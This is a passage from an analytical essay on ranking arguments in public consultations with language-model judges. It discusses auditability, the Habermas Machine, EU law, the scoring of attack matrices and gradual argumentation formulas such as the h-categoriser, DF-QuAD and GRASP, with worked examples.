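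Syed and colleagues go too far when they say that an explanation voters can't check against the public record is indistinguishable from persuasion. The prediction test is another way to check an explanation. An organiser could let a participant edit a submission, predict its new rank from the model's explanation and rerun the model. The test would show whether the explanation is a good guide to the model's behaviour, but it would not produce the ranking, so it can't replace a record of the steps.

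Having the judge write down its evidence before it reaches a verdict may work better. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied judges comparing pairs of summaries and found that irrelevant labels shifted both the verdicts and the explanations. They then had the judge start by writing notes on each summary, with quotations from the source text. The system locked these notes, and the judge had to score and rank the summaries from them alone. This made verdicts and explanations markedly less sensitive to the labels. The scores are still a model's judgements, but someone who objects to a ranking could dispute particular notes and scores.

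### The case for letting measured quality decide

The best evidence against requiring auditability comes from the Habermas Machine. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, each member of a group of up to five people wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted a number of possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a standard voting rule picked the winner. The members then wrote critiques, which the system used to draft a revised statement.

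Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators and saw them as more impartial. The groups were also less divided afterward. The machine took seconds, compared with several minutes for human mediators, and it performed equally well with a demographically representative sample of the UK.

An opponent of Syed and colleagues has a strong argument that, if people prefer the result and end up closer together, refusing to use the system makes them worse off for the sake of checks that few of them will run. Human mediation isn't auditable either. Nobody can recompute a mediator's judgement, and a mediator who explains a choice of wording may also be making up the reason afterwards. Delay has drawbacks too. Tessler and colleagues open with the reform of kidney allocation in the United States, where public consultation led to a widely praised new formula but took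 20 years.

However, the evidence transfers poorly to argument ranking. Members of a small group can read the whole statement and object if it misrepresents them, but a participant who sees five arguments out of 4,000 can't object that an argument they have never read is missing. People could report great satisfaction with a selection that left out the best reply to their own position. There is also no accepted measure of a good ranking comparable to endorsement of a group statement.

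Tessler and colleagues, who designed the machine, accept that the unpredictability of language models can undermine the legitimacy of their output. They describe the voting rule as "a transparent lever" for deciding how much weight different perspectives get, and suggest showing participants the predicted rankings so that they can correct them. For a thousand people, they propose finding common ground at 100 tables of ten, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters, so that participants can inspect the statements at each level. When they tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement. That election applies an open counting rule to opaque predictions, much as GRASP applies an open formula to a judge model's scores.

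### Is auditability a condition of use?

Syed and colleagues don't dispute the Habermas Machine's results. They reply that a binding process may use only auditable mechanisms, and that quality matters only when choosing among those. On this view, an opaque ranker's better performance in an experiment wouldn't justify using it in a binding process, just as nobody would accept a vote count that can't be audited, even if it were accurate.

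The main analogy for exposing the steps is the secret ballot. Democracies treat secrecy as a requirement of the voting procedure, though nobody defends it as the most accurate way to measure preferences. Secrecy even makes some checks impossible, because no one can audit an individual's vote.

The analogy shows that a procedural property can outrank accuracy, but not that auditability is such a property. It even counts partly against auditability, since a secret ballot deliberately gives up some of it to protect voters from bribery and intimidation. How much that protection matters depends on the setting. Members of parliament usually vote in public because their constituents need to hold them to account. Many countries also allow postal voting, which weakens secrecy, to help more people take part. So even the secret ballot seems to be a very weighty benefit with exceptions rather than an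 absolute condition.

The comparison with an unauditable vote count is stronger. A second count could reveal the right result of a vote, but a ranking of arguments has no right answer to check it against, so participants can't judge the procedure by its results and have more need to see how it works. This supports a strong presumption in favour of auditable rankings in binding votes, but doesn't prove that no gain in quality could ever outweigh auditability. Syed and colleagues' position is also easier to defend because the loss in quality they measured was small.

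They limit their claim to binding processes, which excludes most current uses of language models in deliberation. Bowling Green's residents, for example, were contributing ideas, and DSIT's respondents were giving advice. Enríquez and colleagues similarly would keep language models at a distance from formal democratic decisions but welcome them in the informal discussion where people look for information and form opinions. In an online forum, participants can search the full list, read elsewhere or leave, so a ranking has less power over them.

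An official consultation falls in between. It doesn't bind the government, but the people who decide may read only the top-ranked arguments. A sensible test is whether a low-ranked argument has another route to those people. DSIT's officials gave some respondents such a route by reading their emails individually. Without one, the duty to give checkable reasons seems nearly as strong as in a binding vote.

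Auditability isn't enough in any of these settings. Enríquez and colleagues point out that a manipulative system could be fully transparent about its mechanisms and still undermine deliberation. An organiser could publish a formula that favours one side, and participants would still need to notice the bias and have the power to correct it.

### What EU law requires

EU law requires some disclosure, but much less than Syed and colleagues want. The main law is the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Its definition of a recommender system includes systems that determine the order in which a platform displays information. Under Article 27, a platform that uses a recommender system must set out the main parameters in its terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have to change them. It must explain why the system suggests particular information,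 including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If it offers several ways of ordering information, users must be able to switch between them at any time.

Small companies are exempt from these duties. Article 38 also requires very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling.

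Neither article gives users a right to recompute a ranking or to see the inputs behind a particular result. A platform could arguably comply by stating that a language model assesses each argument's quality and explaining why quality carries the most weight. The Act also covers only services normally provided for payment, so a consultation on a ministry's own website probably falls outside it.

The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any system intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. This is narrower than Syed and colleagues suggest when they describe the Act as covering systems used in democratic processes. A tool that ranks arguments for voters before a referendum might qualify, but one that sorts consultation responses for officials would not on this ground. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include automatic logs, human oversight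 and enough information to interpret the output. That information goes mainly to the organisation using the system, not to the voters who see the ranking.

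## Turning a debate into scored attacks

Preparing a debate for GRASP starts with splitting the contributions into individual arguments. A judge model then scores every ordered pair of arguments, and the scores form a table called the attack matrix, which is the input to the ranking formula.

### Separating the arguments

Misra and colleagues could skip the first step because the models that wrote StructDebate produced each argument separately. Consultation responses rarely arrive already divided into arguments. A resident might send three paragraphs containing a complaint about parking, two reasons to keep the high street open to cars and a story about a neighbour. If the organiser splits the two reasons instead of treating them as one argument, the case for closure has two attackers rather than one, and the total incoming attack on it will probably rise.

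Models can do the splitting, but the evidence is mixed on how well they do it. Researchers in this field usually report accuracy as F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns raw debate text into weighted attacks and supports. The system splits the text using a specially trained model with an F1 of 0.92.

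*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) reports much weaker results and identifies splitting text into arguments as the main bottleneck. On one public dataset, the system detected which arguments were linked with an F1 of 0.21 when it had to find the arguments itself, and 0.52 when people had already marked them. Most tests of attack scoring start from separated arguments, so they probably overstate how well the whole process would work on raw submissions.

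### Scoring every ordered pair

One argument can attack another without being attacked in return, so each pair of arguments needs two scores, one for each direction. In the street example, the survey showing that most customers come on foot undermines the shopkeeper's objection, but the objection does not undermine the survey. A debate with n arguments therefore needs n × (n − 1) scores from each judge, which is 380 for 20 arguments and 1,560 for 40.

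For each score, Misra and colleagues give the judge only the text of the two arguments, without the motion, the rest of the debate or the side each argument is on. A score of 0 means that the first argument does not undermine the second at all, and 1 means that it directly contradicts or strongly refutes it.

With invented scores, the matrix for the street debate might look like this. Each row is an attacker and each column is a target.

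| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: children would be safer | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: driving customers would leave | 0.7 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: most customers walk | 0 | 0.8 | – | 0 | 0 |
| D: a car hit a child last spring | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| E: traffic would move to side streets | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Column A adds up to A's total incoming attack of 1.1.

The number of scores needed grows with the square of the number of arguments. Scoring all of StructDebate takes 173,000 scores per judge, or just over a million for six judges, compared with 1,800 calls for direct ranking. Bowling Green's 3,940 ideas would need about 15.5 million scores per judge. Misra and colleagues leave filtering out unpromising pairs to future work.

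Other systems limit which pairs of arguments they compare. Cunningham and colleagues allow a speech in a parliamentary debate to attack only earlier speeches, which halves the number of pairs, and Alfano and colleagues do the same. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, study student essays and compare only arguments in the same paragraph. Neither approach suits a consultation, where the submissions have no meaningful order and the best reply to one response may be in another. An organiser could instead score only pairs on the same topic, but would miss an economic argument that undermines a legal one.

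### How far judges agree on the scores

Misra and colleagues had each of their six judges build its own matrix for every debate, then compared the matrices. For most pairs of judges, the scores had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.95, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly.

These figures may overstate how well the judges agree on the strength of attacks, because two judges can get a high correlation just by recognising which arguments are on opposite sides. In a debate with ten arguments per side, 200 of the 380 ordered pairs cross sides. Suppose two judges give 0 to every same-side pair, and each judge's scores for the opposing pairs average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but the two sets of opposing-pair scores are uncorrelated. Across all 380 pairs, the correlation between the judges' scores would still be about 0.65.

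Misra and colleagues don't report the correlation among opposing pairs alone, which would be more informative. The judges probably agree on more than which side each argument is on, since the rankings computed from their scores have an average correlation of 0.78. But sides clearly matter a lot. In the stop-and-frisk debate, GPT-5.2 Chat found that ten arguments attacked the argument for warrants, and the other side had ten arguments.

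For a debate on breaking up technology monopolies, Misra and colleagues drew each judge's matrix as a graph, with an arrow wherever the score was above 0.6. The six graphs differ a lot in how many arrows they have and where the arrows cluster. Some judges gave a positive score to at least 95% of the pairs, and others to only 50% to 65%. Just over half of the pairs cross sides, so the judges who scored 95% or more as positive must have found many attacks between arguments on the same side.

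Matrices can be highly correlated and still produce different graphs. If one judge scores three attacks at 0.7, 0.65 and 0.3, and another scores them at 0.5, 0.45 and 0.1, the correlation is exactly 1. With a cut-off of 0.6, the first judge's graph has two arrows and the second judge's has none.

GRASP avoids this problem by using the whole matrix, but structural sufficiency, the yes-or-no condition, does not. If every positive score counts as an attack, almost every attacker has an attacker of its own, and almost every argument passes. The condition becomes useful only with a cut-off, and then the choice of judge and cut-off affects which arguments pass. These choices also affect any diagram that an organiser shows to participants.

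### A test against human rebuttals

Agreement between judges doesn't show that their scores are right, so Misra and colleagues also ran a small test on human-written arguments. The website iDebate publishes debates in which each point for or against a motion comes with a counterpoint written to answer it. The researchers took 152 pairs from 12 pages and had six judges score each argument's attack on every other argument on the same page. Five of the judges were the same as before. Llama 4 Scout, whose attack-based rankings had been furthest from the consensus, was unavailable, so a Qwen model replaced it.

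True counterpoints averaged 0.756 as attackers of their points, compared with 0.382 for the other arguments on the page. All six judges scored the true counterpoints higher on average. The AUC was 0.829, so a true counterpoint outscored a randomly chosen other argument about 83% of the time. However, the true counterpoint was the top-scored attacker for only 23.1% of points.

A useful baseline is a judge that can identify which side an argument is on but otherwise guesses. Its expected results follow from the page layout, because every point has one counterpoint on the opposite side, so both sides have the same number of arguments.

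| | Judge models | Recognising sides only |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.829 | 0.75 |
| True counterpoint scored highest | 23.1% | 7.9% |
| True counterpoint in the top three | 49.3% | 23.7% |
| True counterpoint in the top five | 67.4% | 39.5% |

Most of the AUC's gain over a coin flip could come from recognising which side each argument is on. The other rows are better evidence that the judges can tell which argument answers which, because the judges put the true counterpoint first about three times as often as they would by recognising sides alone.

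The 23.1% probably understates the judges' accuracy, since another argument on the page may be a stronger attack than the one the editors wrote. But a counterpoint written to answer a specific point should be easier to match to it than two strangers' submissions are to each other. The pages are also public, so the judges may have seen the pairings in training.

### How well models find attack and support

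Sanayei and colleagues tested a harder version of the task, in which their four models from 2024 had to rank the arguments and also list every attack and support in a debate after reading the whole text. A link counted as correct only if the model identified both arguments and the type of link. On Debatepedia, F1 rose from 0.31 with no worked examples to 0.54 with one and 0.71 with three. On *Twelve Angry Men*, the figures were 0.36, 0.59 and 0.56. The models did best on the play's shortest act. Prompts that helped the models identify links more accurately also tended to improve their rankings.

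The reference graphs in that study have 303 links among 325 arguments, or about one link per argument, while a judge in StructDebate can find ten or more attackers for a single argument. The difference is partly because the annotators seem to have marked which argument responds to which, while Misra and colleagues ask whether one argument would undermine another if both were raised. Their question suits a consultation better, because most respondents haven't read each other's submissions. But because the two questions differ, high accuracy on existing graphs is only indirect evidence for their scores.

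Most other tests give a model one pair of arguments at a time, and the results depend heavily on whether "no relation" is a possible answer. In *Assisted Debate Builder with Large Language Models*, Faugier, Armetta and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on debates from Kialo, a website where users arrange arguments in a tree. The model only had to classify pairs that users had already linked as attack or support, and its F1 was about 0.91.

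*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-5.2. Its accuracy was 91.9% on a dataset with two possible answers and 78.0% on one that also allowed "no argument". This task was easier than scoring attacks in one respect, because the model judged each argument against a fixed thesis instead of another argument.

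*The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) points out that most pairs of arguments in real debates have no direct relation, and cites an F1 of 0.747 for a Llama model that detected and classified links in medical abstracts. Student essays seem to be much harder. In the best set-up that Baba and Chudziak tested on them, one Gemini 2.5 model labelled each pair, and a short debate between models settled the cases where the first model's confidence was low. Its F1 was 0.585 averaged over attack, support and no relation, and 0.427 for attacks alone. The test set had only 42 attacks among 2,407 pairs, so a few different answers would change the attack score noticeably. Holding a debate about every pair made the results worse.

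Cunningham and colleagues ran the most relevant test for public deliberation, using 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored an F1 of 0.78, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the StructDebate judges, scored 0.73. A Llama model trained on eight older argument datasets scored only 0.27, so success on standard datasets may not carry over to political debate.

The specialists who labelled these pairs agreed with each other 76.6% of the time, and Sonnet's answers matched the final labels 74% of the time. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that Sonnet was already close to the level of human agreement. Newer models may well do better on essays, but they have less room to improve on political arguments, which often have no agreed answer.

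### What an attack score leaves out

Misra and colleagues tell the judge to score an argument 0 if it supports the target or is unrelated to it. In the street example, the parent's report of an accident gets a 0 against the case for closure, and so would a complaint about bin collections. This discards a lot of information. When Alfano and colleagues classified all the possible links in ten short debates, they found that 35% to 46% were support, depending on the method.

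Relevance is lost in a similar way. The bin complaint would have a column of zeros because nobody discussing the high street has said anything that undermines it. A strong argument that nobody can answer would have the same column. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by including the proposals in the graph, so they can measure what share of the speeches connects to a proposal, directly or through other speeches.

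Many arguments also rely on unstated assumptions. "The shops take deliveries on Saturday mornings" is an objection to closing the street only if lorries have no other way in. A local reader would know whether they do, but a judge given two short texts without the motion may give the objection a low score. Pietroń and colleagues list implicit criticism among the things models often miss.

Faugier and colleagues give an example in which the missing premise is a fact about a person. One Kialo user argues that athletes' mental health can be damaged by knowing they will never beat a competitor like Caster Semenya. Readers need to know who Semenya is to see how this bears on levelling the playing field in sport. A large model would have that information, but it is much less likely to have information about a town's delivery routes.

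Near-duplicates cause the opposite problem, because they add attacks without adding reasons. If thirty people send in the shopkeeper's objection and each copy scores 0.7, the total attack on the case for closure is 21 instead of 0.7. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that in *ARGORA*, a system in which several models argue about a question, paraphrases often push the strengths in the graph towards the end of the scale, where differences between arguments disappear. The system therefore compares each new argument with those already in the graph and drops it if it is too similar.

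A consultation could do the same, preferably by merging duplicates and keeping a list of who sent them. The threshold for merging would also affect the ranking, so an organiser who wants an auditable process would have to publish it.

### Links drawn by participants

An organiser could instead ask participants which arguments attack which. Kialo's users do this whenever they post, since they have to place each argument beneath another and mark it as for or against. A tree of 40 arguments built this way has 39 links, whereas scoring every ordered pair with a model produces 1,560 scores. The links record support as well as attacks, and a person who knows the town can supply the missing premise about the lorries. Anyone who questions a link can also ask the person who made it.

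Participants make mistakes too. Faugier and colleagues complain of redundant arguments, poor phrasing and links of the wrong type on such platforms. A tree allows each argument only one target, so an objection that undermines five arguments counts against only one unless somebody repeats it. People may also link arguments strategically, for instance by marking a weak reply as an attack on a rival's best argument. Participants' links are easier to attribute than model scores but less complete, and a traditional consultation doesn't collect them.

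The two sources can be combined. The tool that Faugier and colleagues built imports a Kialo debate and has a model check the existing links. While a user writes a new argument, the tool shows how likely the model is to classify it as an attack or as support. The user can then reword the argument or ignore the prediction. For a large consultation, it would be more practical to have a model propose links and ask participants to confirm only the high-scoring ones.

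### Smaller judgements that are still opaque

Splitting a ranking into attack scores doesn't make the scores themselves transparent. Nobody can derive the 0.7 for the shopkeeper's objection from its text, and any explanation the judge gave for it would have the same weaknesses as an explanation of a whole ranking. A reader can more easily check whether one short argument undermines another than whether the score should be 0.7 or 0.5.

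None of these tests includes human ratings of attack strength, and a model's score can depend on the method used to get it. Alfano and colleagues compared two methods using the same small Qwen model. First, they asked the model for a score. Then they took the probabilities it assigned to the answers "attack", "support" and "unrelated", and subtracted the two smaller ones from the largest. For the link from "a carbon tax increases costs" to "a carbon tax reduces CO2 emissions", the first method gave 0.20 and the second gave 0.96.

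The requested scores looked less reliable than the probabilities. In that debate they took only four values, and across all ten debates, 18% of the attacks they produced had a speaker attacking their own argument, compared with 7% for the probabilities. Misra and colleagues also ask for a score, but their judges are much stronger models and are told to use the full range. Probabilities have a different drawback, because a model can be certain that one argument attacks another even when the attack is weak.

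Checking every score is also impractical. At a minute per pair, one judge's matrix for 40 arguments would take 26 hours to read, so people will mostly check the scores that affect their own arguments. This should catch large mistakes, such as a 0.9 for an irrelevant remark, but not a small bias that runs through the whole matrix. If a judge scores every attack on one side's arguments 0.05 too high, no single score will look wrong, but an argument with 20 attackers will have an extra 1.0 of incoming attack, as much as a complete refutation. To find such a bias, someone would have to compare average scores across the two sides, ideally using several judges. Outsiders can do this only if the organiser publishes the full matrices.

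## Computing a ranking from the graph

The attack matrix contains scores but no ranking, so the next step is to apply a formula called a gradual semantics. Researchers have published many of these formulas, and they can rank the same arguments differently. The theory behind them began as a simpler attempt to work out which arguments a reasonable person could accept together.

### Accepted sets

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, wanted to formalise an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". Dung reduced a debate to a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, ignoring their content.

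In Dung's opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. One complains that the other's government does not recognise theirs. The other replies that the lack of recognition is mutual. The first speaker answers that the other government is terrorist, which would justify not recognising it. Nothing attacks this last argument, so it defeats the reply, and both of the first speaker's arguments stand.

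A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if members of the set attack all of the argument's attackers. A conflict-free set is admissible if all its members are acceptable with respect to it. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set.

The grounded extension is the most cautious choice, and anyone can build it in rounds. The first round accepts every argument that has no attackers. Each later round adds every argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments, and the process stops when a round adds nothing.

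In the street debate, B (driving customers would leave) attacks A (children would be safer), and C (most customers walk) attacks B. D, the report of an accident, has no attackers. The first round accepts C and D, and the second adds A because C attacks its only attacker. If someone then raises E, the warning about side streets, the first round accepts C, D and E. No later round accepts A, because E attacks it and nothing attacks E.

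This procedure produces only two ranks, with C, D and E tied at the top and A and B tied at the bottom. *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues, 2016) treats the grounded extension as a ranking with only two levels, and notes that this may be too few for a debate platform with many arguments.

Dung's method also ignores the strength of attacks. If an organiser sets a cut-off of 0.6, E's attack of 0.4 disappears and A is accepted again.

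Mutual attacks cause a further problem. Dung discusses a standard example in which Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker and is not one because he is a Republican. Each argument attacks the other, so there are two preferred extensions, one for each conclusion, and the grounded extension is empty. The grounded extension is empty whenever every argument has at least one attacker, which could easily happen in a consultation on a divisive subject.

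### Structural sufficiency

Misra and colleagues start from structural sufficiency, a looser condition than Dung's. It requires only that every attacker is itself attacked. They describe an attack answered in this way as "neutralised", and four axioms follow.

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Attack sensitivity | An argument fails if any of its attackers has no attacker |
| Defence reinstatement | Attacking an attacker neutralises its attack |
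| Structural locality | An argument has no effect on another unless a path of links leads from it to the other |
| Baseline sufficiency | An argument with no attackers passes |

In Dung's terms, a structurally sufficient argument is acceptable with respect to the set of all arguments in the graph. That set includes refuted arguments, so a refuted argument can still defend another. Suppose that E is absent and a resident shows that the survey behind C was fabricated. Dung's grounded extension then excludes C, includes B and excludes A. But A is still structurally sufficient, because C still attacks B.

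If two arguments attack only each other, both also pass, since each attacks its attacker. Misra and colleagues describe GRASP as a graded version of this condition.

### The h-categoriser

Besnard and Hunter proposed one of the best-known gradual formulas, the h-categoriser, in 2001. An argument with no attackers gets a strength of 1, and every other argument loses strength according to how strong its attackers are. With attack scores included, the formula is:

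s(j) = 1 / (1 + Σ W(i, j) × s(i))

Here s(j) is the strength of argument j, W(i, j) is the score of argument i's attack on j, and Σ means adding up the result for every argument i.

In the street debate, C, D and E have no attackers and score 1. C attacks B with a weight of 0.8, so B's strength is 1 / (1 + 0.8), or 0.556. B attacks A with a weight of 0.7, but B's reduced strength lowers this to 0.7 × 0.556, or 0.389. E's attack on A adds 0.4. A's strength is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.389 + 0.4), or 0.559, just above B's.

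The h-categoriser therefore takes defence into account. C doesn't attack A, but it weakens B and so reduces B's effect on A. A shortcut that ignores the attackers' strengths and computes 1 / (1 + total incoming attack) loses this effect. It gives A 1 / 2.1, or 0.476, and places A below B.

When arguments attack each other in a circle, nobody can calculate one strength before the others. The usual solution is to start every argument at a strength of 1 and apply the formula repeatedly. Two arguments that attack each other at full strength go from 1 to 0.5, then 0.667, 0.6 and 0.625, and settle at about 0.618.

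This always works for the h-categoriser. Libman, Oren and Yun (2024) proved in *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory* that a large family of formulas, including the h-categoriser with any non-negative attack scores, settles on a single set of strengths from any starting point. Their proof uses the fact that raising the strengths on the right of the formula can only lower the results on the left.

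### DF-QuAD, base scores and support

The h-categoriser ignores support, so the accident report D does not raise A's score. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues) introduced DF-QuAD, a formula that counts support, for debates laid out as structured decision problems. *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* (Rago, Čyras and Toni) then adapted it to bipolar graphs, which contain both attack and support.

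DF-QuAD gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, its strength before anyone responds to it. To update argument j, the formula first combines all its attackers into one number and all its supporters into another:

Att = 1 − the product of (1 − s(i)) over all attackers i

Sup = 1 − the product of (1 − s(k)) over all supporters k

Both are 0 if there are no such arguments. With b(j) as the base score, the strength is then:

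- s(j) = b(j) × (1 − (Att − Sup)) if Att is at least as large as Sup
- s(j) = b(j) + (1 − b(j)) × (Sup − Att) if Sup is larger

If every argument in the street debate has a base score of 0.5, then C, D and E stay at 0.5 and B falls to 0.25. A's attackers, B and E, have a combined strength of 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and D's support is 0.5. The difference is 0.125, so A ends at 0.5 × 0.875, or 0.438. Without D, A would fall to 0.188, below B. This version of the formula ignores attack scores, so it gives E's attack, scored 0.4, the same weight as B's, scored 0.7.

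Some results look odd. In *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) point out that a single attacker with a strength of 1 reduces an unsupported argument to 0, whatever its base score. An argument with two such attackers and one supporter with a strength of 1 keeps its base score, as it would with no attackers or supporters.

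Someone also has to choose the base scores. Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, describe systems that take these scores from experts or users' votes, and propose deriving them from a user's order of priorities. In their example, a robot feeding a patient must choose a pace. With a base score of 0.5 for all six arguments, a related formula favours feeding quickly by 0.505 to 0.5. When the arguments about safety get higher base scores than those about enjoyment, it favours feeding slowly by 0.54 to 0.45.

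This flexibility is an advantage when the decision is about one patient's meal. In a public consultation, however, unequal base scores would give some arguments a head start that the organiser would have to justify. Basing the scores on votes would make the ranking partly reflect popularity, which it is not meant to measure.

### The GRASP update

GRASP has no base scores. It keeps the h-categoriser's penalty for attacks and adds a direct bonus for defence:

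G(j) = (1 + β × Σ D(k, j) × s(k)) / (1 + α × Σ W(i, j) × s(i))

The denominator is the same as the h-categoriser's, except that α sets how much attacks count. In the numerator, D(k, j) is how strongly argument k defends argument j, and β sets how much defence counts. When α is 1 and β is 0, the formula is the same as the h-categoriser.

In their main experiments, Misra and colleagues calculate D by multiplying the attack matrix by itself (D = W²). To find how much k defends j, they multiply the two attack scores for every argument i that k attacks and that attacks j, then add up the products. Each product is high only if both attacks are strong. C attacks B at 0.8 and B attacks A at 0.7, so C's defence of A is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

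GRASP accepts any other table of non-negative defence scores, so an organiser could add direct support to D. The published code also sets the diagonal of D to 0. Otherwise, an argument that attacks its own attacker would count as its own defender.

Every argument starts at 1. In each round, GRASP mixes the old strength with the new result, a step known as damping:

new s(j) = (1 − γ) × old s(j) + γ × G(j)

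In the main setting, γ is 0.9, so each argument's strength moves nine-tenths of the way to its new value in each round. Damping affects how the strengths reach their final values but not the values themselves, because any set of strengths that G leaves unchanged is also unchanged under the damped version. The code stops when every strength changes by less than one ten-billionth in a round, or after 2,000 rounds.

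At the main settings of α = 1 and β = 0.6, GRASP gives A a strength of (1 + 0.6 × 0.56) / 1.789, or 0.747. B stays at 0.556, so the two differ by about 0.19, compared with 0.003 under the h-categoriser.

### A four-argument example

Misra and colleagues illustrate GRASP with a graph small enough to solve by hand. The central claim is a1. Argument a3 attacks a1 and a4 attacks a3, each with a score of 1.0, and a2 attacks a4 with a score of 0.3. They set α to 1 and β to 0.5, and use no damping.

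There are two defences in this graph. By attacking a3, a4 defends a1 with a strength of 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0. By attacking a4, a2 defends a3 with a strength of 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3. As the graph has no circles, the final strengths can be worked out in order, starting with the argument that has no attackers:

- a2 has no attackers or defenders, so its strength is 1 / 1 = 1.000.
- a4 faces an attack of 0.3 × 1 and has no defenders, so its strength is 1 / 1.3 = 0.769.
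- a3 faces an attack of 1 × 0.769, and a2's defence adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.15 to the top line, which gives 1.15 / 1.769 = 0.650.
- a1 faces an attack of 1 × 0.650, and a4's defence adds 0.5 × 1 × 0.769 = 0.385, which gives 1.385 / 1.650 = 0.839.

The repeated updates reach the same values in three rounds. After the first round, a1 is at 0.750, below a4, because a3 attacked it at full strength. In the second round, a1 rises to 0.879 and passes a4. In the third, it falls to 0.839 as a3 regains a little strength.

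Other formulas give a different order.

| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP, β = 0.5 | 0.839 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.769 | a2, a1, a4, a3 |
| h-categoriser | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.565 | 0.769 | a2, a4, a1, a3 |
| One-step shortcut | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.769 | a2, a4, then a1 and a3 tied |

GRASP ranks the defended claim above its defender, reversing the h-categoriser's order, because it counts defence twice. If nothing attacked a3, the attacker, the defended claim a1 would score 0.5. The defender's attack lowers a3's score to 0.650, which raises a1's to 0.606. The h-categoriser includes only this indirect effect. GRASP also adds a direct bonus that raises a1's score from 0.606 to 0.839, more than two-thirds of the total gain.

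Misra and colleagues justify the bonus on the grounds that formulas like the h-categoriser treat attacks independently and don't explicitly model defence. That is true of the one-step shortcut, but in the full h-categoriser a defence already raises the score of the argument it protects, so the bonus needs a different justification. One possible justification is that an answered objection should lower an argument's score very little, whereas under the h-categoriser much of the reduction remains even after a very strong reply.

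The ranking also depends on the size of the bonus. The published code uses a default β of 0.25, while the main experiments use 0.6. At 0.25, a1 scores 0.742 and falls below a4 again. The two change places when β is about 0.32.

The example also shows that a high GRASP score doesn't indicate that an argument is structurally sufficient. a3 meets the yes-or-no condition because a2 attacks its attacker, while a4 fails because nothing attacks a2. GRASP's graded ranking nevertheless places a4 above a3, which seems sensible because a2's attack is weak. Dung's grounded extension, which ignores the scores, accepts a2 and a3 and rejects the central claim.

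### When an answered objection beats no objection

In a chain of three arguments, GRASP's bonus can lift an argument above one that nobody has attacked. Suppose Z attacks Y and Y attacks X, both with a score of 1.0. At the main settings:

- Z has no attackers and scores 1.
- Y scores 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.
- X scores (1 + 0.6 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) = 1.6 / 1.5 = 1.067.

X would have scored 1 if nobody had objected to it, so an objection and a good reply have improved its position. Under the h-categoriser, the same exchange would have lowered X to 0.667.

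This breaks a principle called void precedence, which requires every unattacked argument to rank above every attacked one. Bonzon and colleagues found that all six ranking formulas they compared satisfy it, and they include it among six properties that any such formula should have. They consider unattacked arguments obviously the best in a graph.

They also proved that void precedence is incompatible with another attractive principle, under which adding a line of defence (a new attacker and a reply to it) always improves an argument's rank. Adding one to an unattacked argument gives it an attacker, so its rank must fall under void precedence but rise under the other principle. In the chain of three, GRASP follows the second principle.

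The bonus has some justification in a consultation. An argument without attackers may be irrelevant, like the complaint about bin collections, whereas there is arguably more reason to accept one that has survived a serious objection. But a campaigner could exploit the bonus by posting a forceful objection to their own argument and then refuting it.

In a full-strength chain, X scores above 1 only if β is above 0.5, so this would not happen with the code's default. When β is 0.6, even an imperfect refutation can raise a score above 1. An argument with one attacker scores above 1, however strong the original attack was, if unattacked arguments attack that attacker with a total strength of more than about 0.88.

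Two other principles also conflict. Cardinality precedence ranks an argument higher than another if it has fewer attackers. Quality precedence ranks an argument lower than another if one of its attackers is stronger than all of the other's attackers. If one argument has a single strong attacker and another has two weak ones, cardinality precedence favours the first and quality precedence favours the second, so no formula can satisfy both.

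### Whether the scores settle

A ranking from repeated updates is meaningful only if the updates lead somewhere. Misra and colleagues prove that GRASP settles on a single set of strengths, from any starting values between 0 and 2, if α and β are small enough:

α ≤ 1 / (4 × largest column total of W)

β ≤ 1 / (4 × largest column total of D)

The largest column total of W is the total attack on the most heavily attacked argument, and the largest column total of D is the total defence of the most heavily defended one.

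The proof has two steps. The first shows that strengths between 0 and 2 stay in that range. An argument's new strength differs from 1 by at most β times its incoming defence plus α times its incoming attack. The bounds on α and β limit each term to 0.5, a quarter of the maximum strength, so their sum is at most 1.

The second step shows that one round of updates shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of strengths to at most three-quarters of its previous size. Such an update is called a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating it leads to exactly one set of strengths.

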